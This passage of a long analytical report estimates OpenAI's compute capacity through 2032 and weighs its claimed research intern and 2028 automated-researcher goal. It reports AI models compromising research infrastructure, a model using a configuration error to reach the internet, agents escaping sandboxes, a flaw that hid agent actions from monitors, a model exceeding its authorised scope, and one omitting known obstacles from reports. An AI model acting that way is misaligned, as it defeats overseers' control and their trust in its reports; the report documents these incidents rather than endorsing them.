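| End of 2028 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| End of 2030 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| End of 2032 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 42.0 | 21.8 | 21.0 |

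The delays apply only to capacity that had not started by early December 2026, when the central case has about 3.7 GW running. The late columns also assume that, after 2028, the newer campuses grow evenly between the dates in the first table.

The high case for March 2028 looks doubtful, because OpenAI would need to add more than 9 GW in sixteen months, and nobody has published building dates that come close to this. For 2032, the central case is more likely to be too low, because it includes only projects that OpenAI has already announced, and OpenAI has six years to sign more. Even the high case for 2032 is far below the 250 GW that Altman hopes to have by 2033. The Information considers that goal unlikely without a breakthrough such as nuclear fusion or AI servers in space.

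### What a delay would change

A delay would reduce running compute the most at the end of 2028. If everything is a year late, the central case for that date falls from 12.2 GW to 6.3 GW, because so many campuses are due in the second half of that year. By 2030 a one-year delay lowers the central case by only 2 GW, since most of the late buildings would have opened by then.

Delays have a smaller but still large effect on capacity in March 2028. A six-month delay lowers it by a quarter, and a twelve-month delay lowers it by about 40%. A twelve-month delay would leave OpenAI with 2.9 GW in the low case, which is less than the central estimate for September 2026, and 6.7 GW in the high case.

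A six-month delay is quite likely for any single site, given that Abilene finished about five months late. The same delay at every site and every cloud supplier is less likely, though something like a chip shortage or a change in the law could delay many sites together.

The November 2026 midterm elections made the second of these more likely. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on data-centre construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. The day after the elections, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has not announced any cuts or postponements, and Friar told CNBC later that week that the company would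 keep building, according to The Indian Express.

New restrictions would probably harm capacity due by March 2028 less than later projects. Much of the earlier capacity is in existing cloud data centres or on sites where construction has started, and Shackelford County already has its full gas-plant permit. The Georgia and PORTS-Pike projects are more exposed. They make up 3.4 GW of the central case in 2030 and 6.6 GW in 2032, and candidates who favour restrictions won races in Georgia and Ohio.

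## Was the research intern built before the contracted compute arrived?

By the central estimate, OpenAI had about 3.1 GW running in September 2026, when it announced that it had built the intern. That was roughly a tenth of the 30 GW it was planning, so most of the planned compute was still to come. Some of the 3.1 GW had started only weeks earlier, too late to help with training, so the intern was built with less than that. The answer also depends on whether OpenAI had really met the goal by then, because a later date would give more of the new capacity time to contribute.

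### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI supported its claim with data on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. It did not publish scores on a fixed set of research tasks.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday and points out that it measures running time, not productivity. If one agent starts three others and all four run for an hour, that counts as four agent-hours, even if a person could have done the job in twenty minutes.

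The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the API prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for a large part of the 3.1. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

The success rates are more relevant to the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups. They cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, which probably favours well-defined tasks like fixing a bug. Researchers also learn what agents are good at, and if they stopped delegating tasks that usually failed, success rates would rise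 without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also says researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which may push success rates down.

Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, because the intern is supposed to work under human direction, and a researcher who corrects an agent once still saves most of a day. The length of the tasks is a bigger problem, because eight hours is one working day and OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, and its written summary gives no success rate for tasks lasting several days.

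Some of the more convincing evidence is that researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. People don't usually stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting it somewhere else, but troubleshooting is only a small part of research.

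Outside commentators have mostly reinterpreted OpenAI's figures. Gear Live objects that the evidence is mostly about spending and volume. Jungco describes the intern as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers, which fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output. Neither tested the system. GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which is some evidence that OpenAI's models can contribute to science outside AI research. But one result doesn't show how often an agent can finish an ordinary research task.

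On the October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI probably has one, but there is still no proof that its agents can reliably do several days' work.

### Where OpenAI trained the models

The intern may use more than one model, and OpenAI has not said which. Researchers were using agents throughout the January-to-July period, which included several model releases. The two models with the best-documented training are GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and Astra, released on 3 September, three days before the announcement.

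On 29 April, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as its latest model and said it had trained it at Abilene, on Oracle's cloud with Nvidia GB200 systems. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 became fully operational around 26 September 2025, which gives a lead time of about seven months. The lead time is ten months or a little more if counted from the first racks in June 2025, and four months if counted from the opening of Building 2.

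Seven months is the best of these figures for the lead-time test because it is measured from when a whole building was available. It is still approximate, since OpenAI could have started training on part of the building before September or spent the first weeks on other work. Its staff also presumably used GPT-5.5 before customers could, which would shorten the lead time for internal use.

OpenAI also trained Astra at Abilene, as Oracle has said. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark telling reporters that Astra was the first model the company had "pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs at our Stargate site in Texas". (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) The chips were Grace Blackwell, according to a post by Nvidia's Jensen Huang quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang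 says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, so the main run did not use Vera Rubin.

A training run on more than 100,000 GPUs needed at least two Abilene buildings, which hold about 50,000 each. The second opened around 24 December 2025, a little over eight months before Astra's release. Because the total was above 100,000, OpenAI may also have used Buildings 3 and 4, but Epoch AI thinks they were not running until 23 May 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days. Training that started on 23 May would have ended between 21 August and 20 September, leaving little or no time for testing before the release. OpenAI more likely started on the first two buildings and perhaps added racks from the next two as they arrived.

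The unofficial tracker *GPT 6* estimates that training began around January 2026 and pretraining ended around July. A January start would fit the opening of Building 2, but six months is much longer than Infobae's estimate. OpenAI was also preparing GPT-5.5 for release that spring, so it may not have been able to give Astra both buildings from the start.

| Abilene capacity | Start | Time to GPT-5.5, by 29 April 2026 | Time to Astra, 3 September 2026 |
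|---|---|---|---|
| First racks | June 2025 | 10 to 11 months | 14 to 15 months |
| Building 1 | 26 September 2025 | 7 months | 11 months |
| Building 2 | 24 December 2025 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Buildings 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Opened after the release | 3 months |

Astra's eight months may be longer than OpenAI would normally need. The training run was OpenAI's largest "by far", and OpenAI then delayed the release by an unspecified time to add safeguards.

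### Testing the 2025 chip deals

The research intern is due on 6 September 2026, so a seven-month lead time puts the cutoff at 6 February 2026. On that date, Abilene had two running buildings with 206 MW of IT capacity, or 255,000 H100-equivalents. This was about 11% of the 1.9 GW OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and about 15% of its estimated computing power.

The first deliveries under the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals were due in the second half of 2026, too late to help train the intern by September. Even if all three suppliers had delivered on 1 July, a seven-month lead time would have put the first resulting model in February 2027. The delays to the first gigawatts therefore did not affect the intern's training.

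New chips could still have run the intern during the summer, but there is little sign that they did on any scale. AMD's systems were only starting to ship in volume, Broadcom's chip was not yet ready for production, and nobody has confirmed that OpenAI was using its cloud partners' first Vera Rubin racks.

OpenAI was still using Blackwell for important work after the announcement. Harris (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, that Astra's fastest mode ran on Blackwell GPUs. Philippe Tillet, OpenAI's inference lead, said in the same article that Nvidia's tools and documentation had helped make OpenAI's models good at programming both Blackwell and Rubin chips. OpenAI was therefore preparing for Rubin, but this doesn't show that it had much Rubin capacity.

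Two other ways of dating the intern's completion would give the same result for the chip deals. Readers who doubt the September claim might choose a later date, and those who think heavy use is the best sign of success might choose June, when the agents' running time overtook the human staff's working time.

| When the intern is taken to exist | Cutoff with a 7-month lead time | IT capacity running at Abilene by the cutoff | Confirmed AMD, Broadcom or Vera Rubin capacity by the cutoff |
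|---|---|---|---|
| Start of June 2026 | Start of November 2025 | 103 MW | None |
| 6 September 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 206 MW | None |
| End of December 2026 | End of May 2026 | Up to 412 MW | None |

The intern therefore came before nearly all of the AMD, Broadcom and Vera Rubin capacity, but after some of OpenAI's contracted compute at Abilene, which OpenAI used under a contract with Oracle. Abilene's first two buildings opened in time to help, and OpenAI used the site for both models whose training locations are known.

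The role of the older cloud capacity is less certain, because OpenAI has not said where its agents run or where its researchers do their experiments. But the older machines very likely did much of the work. At the February cutoff, almost nine-tenths of OpenAI's capacity was outside Abilene. The agents that researchers used in January probably relied on models older than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI would have had to train most of those models elsewhere, since Abilene had no full building until late September 2025.

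OpenAI gave no GPU count in September, so it is also unclear whether the intern runs on the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that Altman had expected. OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough check. If it has 2,000 researchers and each uses $7,000 a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $3.5 billion, or 7% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The daily figure is probably generous, because about nine in ten researchers use less than that. Seven percent of OpenAI's average capacity for the year would be about 0.2 GW, or around 100,000 GPUs. The true number is probably lower, since API prices normally include a profit margin. That falls short of Altman's figure, unless he was also counting the GPUs used for experiments and training.

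### Did more compute speed up the research?

OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also "grown significantly since 2025".

Either change could explain the rise. A researcher whose agent writes the code can prepare more experiments in a week, and a researcher with twice as many GPUs can run more of them without waiting. The two may depend on each other, because faster coding doesn't help much if every experiment then sits in a queue. To separate the effects, OpenAI would need to compare teams that had similar amounts of compute but used agents to different degrees, and it has not reported such a comparison. A count of experiments also doesn't measure their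 size or whether anyone learned anything from them.

Compute was scarce. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop some projects, such as the video generator Sora. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited first release of Astra would give the company time to scale up its compute, because Astra is "a very large model". With more running capacity, OpenAI would probably have run more experiments and released Astra more widely. Still, by its own account, OpenAI met the September goal with the capacity it had.

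### The restrictions of July and August

Security rules held back some of OpenAI's most important training for part of the summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated software environments where a model can run code. OpenAI needed them for reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

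OpenAI soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the compute used for RL fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The company also paused RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Some RL on Astra-class models continued, but between 20 July and 6 August most of it, by GPU allocation, was for testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help. It then required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

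These percentages also show roughly how OpenAI had divided the GPUs. Suppose Astra-class models started the week with 100 GPUs. They would have lost 59.2, and the other models would have gained about 50.3, which is 85% of that loss. Since that gain was a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with about 293. The Astra-class share of the allocation therefore fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%. These estimates cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, which had already shrunk after 20 July.

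OpenAI says the pattern is "consistent with substitution", and researchers told the company that they had found other uses for the compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* suggests that restrictions on one model may move compute to other research without slowing the overall pace. The figures support the idea that compute moved, but they are weaker evidence about pace, because an experiment on an older model may teach researchers much less than the Astra experiment it replaced.

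The switch might also help explain August's record number of experiments per experimenter. Astra is unusually large, so the GPUs for one Astra experiment could probably run several experiments on smaller models, which would raise the count without adding GPUs.

Oracle was still adding chips at Abilene during these weeks. It had delivered Buildings 5 and 6 by 10 September, but they could not have sped up Astra much in August, because OpenAI would first have had to make them secure enough to run it.

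## How much of the contracted compute can help build a researcher by March 2028?

When OpenAI built the intern, almost none of the capacity in its 2025 chip deals had arrived. It has about eighteen more months to build the automated AI researcher, so more of that capacity can contribute, but most will arrive too late. If capacity must be running seven months before March 2028 to help train the system, about a fifth of the contracted total will be ready in time. Nearly three-quarters will start running after March 2028.

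### Counting back from March 2028

OpenAI has specified the month but not the day, so the calculation uses the last day, 31 March 2028. A seven-month lead time, as observed for GPT-5.5, puts the cutoff at the end of August 2027.

A seven-month lead time may be too short. Astra took at least eight months, and OpenAI has since begun requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Allowing twelve months puts the cutoff at the end of March 2027.

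An eighteen-month lead time is a better guide for capacity that OpenAI wants for experiments, because experiments come before the final training run. A machine that comes online a month before that run can train the model but can't do much to improve its design. This lead time put the cutoff at the end of September 2026.

The central estimate reaches 22.6 GW at the end of 2032. The PORTS-Pike lease covers another 3.7 GW that would start even later, for a total of 26.3 GW. This count of contracted capacity is slightly generous because it includes the 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, which is only announced, and an allowance for cloud contracts that don't state a size in gigawatts.

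| Lead time | Cutoff | In time: running by the cutoff | Coincides: starts between the cutoff and 31 March 2028 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | End of August 2027 | 5.4 GW (21%) | 2.0 GW (8%) | 18.9 GW (72%) |
| 12 months | End of March 2027 | 4.3 GW (16%) | 3.1 GW (12%) | 18.9 GW (72%) |
| 18 months | End of September 2026 | 3.1 GW (12%) | 4.3 GW (16%) | 18.9 GW (72%) |

The capacities are IT capacity, and everything after September 2026 is projected. Rounding makes the top row add up to 101%.

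These shares include 1.7 GW of older machines that OpenAI was already using outside Abilene at the end of 2025. Without them, 15% of the other 24.6 GW meets the seven-month cutoff. The share of computing power is lower still, because the campuses that open later will have newer chips.

With a seven-month lead time, 3.5 GW of compute is ready in time in the low case and 9.3 GW in the high case. If every site and supplier slips by six months, the central figure falls from 5.4 to 4.1 GW. The eighteen-month cutoff has already passed, so delays can't change that row. The twelve-month cutoff is less than four months away, so only machines now close to completion can meet it.

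Most of the growth before the seven-month cutoff comes from cloud companies. The central case adds about 2.3 GW between the end of September 2026 and the end of August 2027, including 1.7 GW of new cloud capacity, 0.35 GW at Oracle's campuses and 0.2 GW in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's research capacity in 2027 therefore depends mainly on rentals about which outsiders have very little information.

OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and 5.4 GW would be 2.8 times as much after twenty months. Its capacity had been tripling every year, and at that rate it would have grown about sixfold over the same period. On the central estimate, OpenAI would therefore be building the researcher while its compute was growing more slowly than before, at least in gigawatts.

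### How much of it goes to research

The best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up almost three-quarters of the combined total. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion.

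According to Epoch AI, only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data, which is training material made by AI.

Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, which is 56% of its reported total compute spending of $16 billion. This fits the roughly even split in Epoch AI's later work. The R&D share therefore fell by about 17 percentage points in a year, while R&D compute spending almost doubled.

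No comparable split of the $50 billion for 2026 appears to be public, but OpenAI's revenue forecast allows a rough estimate for 2027. CNA (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion that year. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 49% of its revenue on inference. At the same ratio, it would spend about $51 billion on inference in 2027, enough for 3.8 GW at the Oracle contract's price. The central case has an average of about 5 GW running that year, which would leave only about a quarter of the capacity for research.

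That ratio is probably too high by now, because newer chips and models have made inference cheaper. For half of the 5 GW to go to research, inference would have to cost no more than about a third of revenue. This seems achievable, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect a nearly even split. A lab can improve its results either by training a better model or by letting a model compute for longer, and if it can trade one for the other freely, it should devote similar amounts of compute to each. Half is a reasonable central assumption for research's share, but a quarter is possible.

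For a worked example, take the seven-month lead time and give research half of the capacity:

- OpenAI has 5.4 GW running at the end of August 2027, and 2.7 GW of it goes to research.
- If final training runs again take 10% of research compute, they get the equivalent of 0.27 GW for a year.
- If OpenAI uses all of this on a single four-month run, the run can draw on 0.81 GW.

Abilene has 0.82 GW of IT capacity and about 400,000 GPUs, roughly four times as many as OpenAI has said it used for Astra. OpenAI could therefore train the researcher there without waiting for another campus to open. Even if research got only a quarter of the capacity, the training run could use half of Abilene.

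The estimate for experiments is more sensitive to the assumptions. Over the year, the example leaves 2.4 GW for experiments, synthetic data and other research, but less is running early enough to shape the design. Half of the capacity is about 2.2 GW at the twelve-month cutoff and about 1.6 GW at the eighteen-month cutoff.

### Does progress depend on more compute?

The late arrival of most of the capacity matters less if better algorithms or more AI labour can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. If every truck needs a driver, trucks and drivers are complements instead, and a firm with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh truck.

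Compute could be a bottleneck because ideas have to be tested, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Epoch AI gives this as the reason most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. If agents prepare more experiments than the available GPUs can run, the extra ones wait in a queue.

On the other hand, better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can design them more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and drop bad ideas sooner. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute pushes labs to look for efficient methods and try risky ideas. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with less compute than the leading American labs, has produced several important algorithms. A lab with much larger training runs has more to lose when a risky idea fails, so it may stick to familiar methods.

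Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one per company and year. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), from this relationship:

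ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses σ% more compute per employee. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In this baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

In their second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. As frontier models grow, each experiment takes more compute. This model's estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect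 complements.

Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight, and AI agents multiply research labour by ten while compute stays the same. Total research effort then rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero.

Both estimates come from the same data, but they differ because the models define the price of compute differently. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is correct. The baseline has better data, and the frontier model has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

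OpenAI still faces the choice that the frontier model describes, between larger final training runs and more frontier-sized experiments. If its new machines deliver as much computing power per watt as Abilene's, it would have roughly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of August 2027, about 3.5 times as many as at the end of 2025. Training compute for leading models has historically grown at least fourfold a year, or about tenfold in twenty months. If OpenAI kept up that pace, it could run only about a third as many frontier-sized experiments as before. To run as many as before, it would have to let its final runs grow more slowly.

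OpenAI has changed how it uses its compute before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than the older GPT-4.5, but thinks its total development, including experiments, probably used more. The smaller final run therefore doesn't show that progress no longer needs more compute. Epoch AI also predicted that the next flagship would go back to a larger run than GPT-4.5's, as Astra did.

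Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. Half of 6 million H100-equivalents could support 30 to 75 runs of that size at once. OpenAI won't be short of compute for testing ideas at the scale of early 2025, but the researcher may depend on ideas that only work on much larger models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more demanding question. They want to know when AI could keep speeding up its own development without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

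- The return to research effort. They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capabilities. They put this at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.
- The effect of more capable AI on research. This is the hardest to measure.

With the first two numbers fixed, one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the product to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the effect has been growing. They also list experimental, training and inference compute among the bottlenecks that could weaken the effect.

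OpenAI doesn't need self-sustaining acceleration to build the researcher, but as long as the product is below 1, it needs other inputs to keep growing. Of those inputs, it has contracted most heavily for compute.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute. In a similar survey for its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute and, separately, how much of its headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

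Researchers seem to consider losing 30% of their compute about as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues. If the effect of each input is proportional, losing 1% of compute hurts about 1.4 times as much as losing 1% of staff. Only 101 people took part, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but they work with these limits every day, and their answers suggest that compute is scarce and that agents can make up for losing some of it.

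More and better AI labour can probably get more research out of a fixed amount of compute, but it's unlikely to replace several gigawatts of it. So the capacity due by mid-2027 is valuable for building the researcher, whichever of Whitfill and Wu's models is closer to the truth.

### Training the researcher and running copies of it

OpenAI has to train the researcher only once, but it can run thousands of copies. The 2.0 GW of compute that starts between the end of August 2027 and the end of March 2028 would mainly help run those copies.

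Internal use of agents already takes a noticeable amount of compute. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. If 2,000 researchers each used $23,000 a day for 250 days, they would use $11.5 billion a year, or 23% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. The same calculation with August's figures gave 7%. Both estimates are deliberately high, but use has more than tripled in about two months.

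At the Oracle contract's price, $11.5 billion pays for about 0.9 GW, so the 2.0 GW that coincides with the milestone could support at least twice as much agent work as OpenAI's researchers did in October.

October's median was 62% higher than September's, but part of that growth may have been a recovery, because OpenAI stopped internal use of its most capable models for the last part of September. The longer trend is still steep. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it can't grow that much again.

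AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress written by former OpenAI researchers and others, projects how a leading lab would divide its compute once AI does most of the research. Running the AI researchers takes only 5 to 10%, while their experiments take 35% and synthetic data takes 20%. For OpenAI in March 2028, that would be 0.4 to 0.7 GW for running copies of the researcher and 2.6 GW for their experiments. These are guesses about a fictional company, but they fit the argument that experiments remain a bottleneck, because each extra copy also needs compute to test its ideas.

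More copies also won't help with work that the system can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets a lab get more AI research from the same compute, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in its model are complements, so the remaining human tasks limit total output however many copies are running. If OpenAI's agents can run experiments but still can't tell which ones are worth running, the machines that arrive in early 2028 will be less useful than their number suggests. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to estimate how serious those would be.

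### Pauses, safety tests and money

OpenAI lost research time in 2026 even when it had machines available. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted RL and internal use of those models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began.

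During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

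Safety also affected releases. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor in November and announced it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The public waited only about a month longer for a new Astra model, though OpenAI may have had to redo part of its training.

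Eleven days is short compared with the eighteen months that were left until the end of March 2028, but repeated pauses would be more serious. The eleven-day pause and the two-week RL pause in the summer put some of OpenAI's most important training on hold for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. If OpenAI lost a third of its time this way while building the researcher, seven months of work would take ten and a half. The cutoff would move to the middle of May 2027, when OpenAI has about 4.6 GW in the central case instead of 5.4 GW. This is pessimistic, because the summer pause did not stop all training.

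Safety work also takes people away from other projects. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was shifting resources toward safety. According to OpenAI's November report, documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new staff, and some of the work may help build the researcher, since OpenAI can't use thousands of agents for research if it has to keep shutting them down.

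Money could limit OpenAI's compute before the cutoffs pass. The Information's report, as summarised by CNA, puts OpenAI's cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling. If revenue fell 20% short of the $105 billion target, OpenAI would have $21 billion less, enough to rent about 1.6 GW for a year. It could borrow more or cut research compute, which doesn't bring in revenue straight away.

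### Is March 2028 realistic?

OpenAI's November report is more informative than its September claim of "strong progress" because it gives success rates for agents working without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures also make the September claim about the intern look weaker. A month after OpenAI declared success, agents working alone failed about two-thirds of the tasks that take up to one day, and the intern is supposed to handle tasks that take a few days. The claim can still be true only if people give the agents a lot of direction.

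The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

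The rates for analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The article also notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

Agents contribute least to choosing what to research. According to the Russian report, staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that the models' main ideas still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

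OpenAI's formal risk assessment points to faster progress. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. High is below "Critical", which the model has reached in cybersecurity. The system card also reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If such a model were used as a researcher, a supervisor who read only its reports could miss problems.

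If the odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks kept improving at the rate seen between March and October, agents would complete about 92% of them by March 2028. This projection is rough because it relies on two data points, and researchers changed the tasks they delegated between them.

Even a 92% chance of success on each day's work would be low for a long project. A three-month project has about 60 working days. If an agent had to succeed on every one of them, it would finish without a failure less than 1% of the time. At 99% a day, it would succeed 55% of the time. Agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so the true odds would be better, but OpenAI needs large gains in reliability as well as more compute.

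In March 2028, OpenAI will probably have a system that fits its September 2026 description, an AI that advances research under human supervision, because people can catch the system's failures and OpenAI's agents already do part of this work. OpenAI seems less likely than not to meet its original goal of a system that autonomously delivers larger research projects by then, but the rate of improvement in 2026 makes it a serious possibility.

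Compute doesn't rule out either version. Abilene should be large enough for the final training run, and by the end of August 2027 OpenAI should have nearly three times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. A shortage could still slow the experiments before that run, and the new cloud capacity due in the first half of 2027 matters most for those. Shackelford County can add only one or two buildings before the seven-month cutoff, and PORTS-Pike, Georgia and the campuses in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan can't help train the researcher unless OpenAI misses its date.

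## What does capacity due after March 2028 say about superintelligence?

About 19 GW of OpenAI's contracted capacity should start running after March 2028, too late to help build the automated researcher. Some of it could still help build superintelligence, depending on what Altman meant by "a few thousand days". But these start dates are weak evidence of when OpenAI expects superintelligence, because data centres this large would have opened in roughly the same years whatever the company expected.

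### When do "a few thousand days" end?

Altman's essay is dated 23 September 2024, and 2,000 days after that date falls in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032, 4,000 in September 2035 and 5,000 in June 2038. Each extra thousand days adds two years and nine months, which is longer than the gap between OpenAI's dates for the intern and the researcher.

Readers have interpreted "a few thousand days" differently. VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, which would have meant June 2027, but "a few thousand" means more than one thousand. Lockwood, who collects AI forecasts on a personal website, read the phrase as "the shorter end of a decade", which suggests 2,000 or 3,000 days. Three thousand is probably the more natural reading, since people usually call two of something "a couple".

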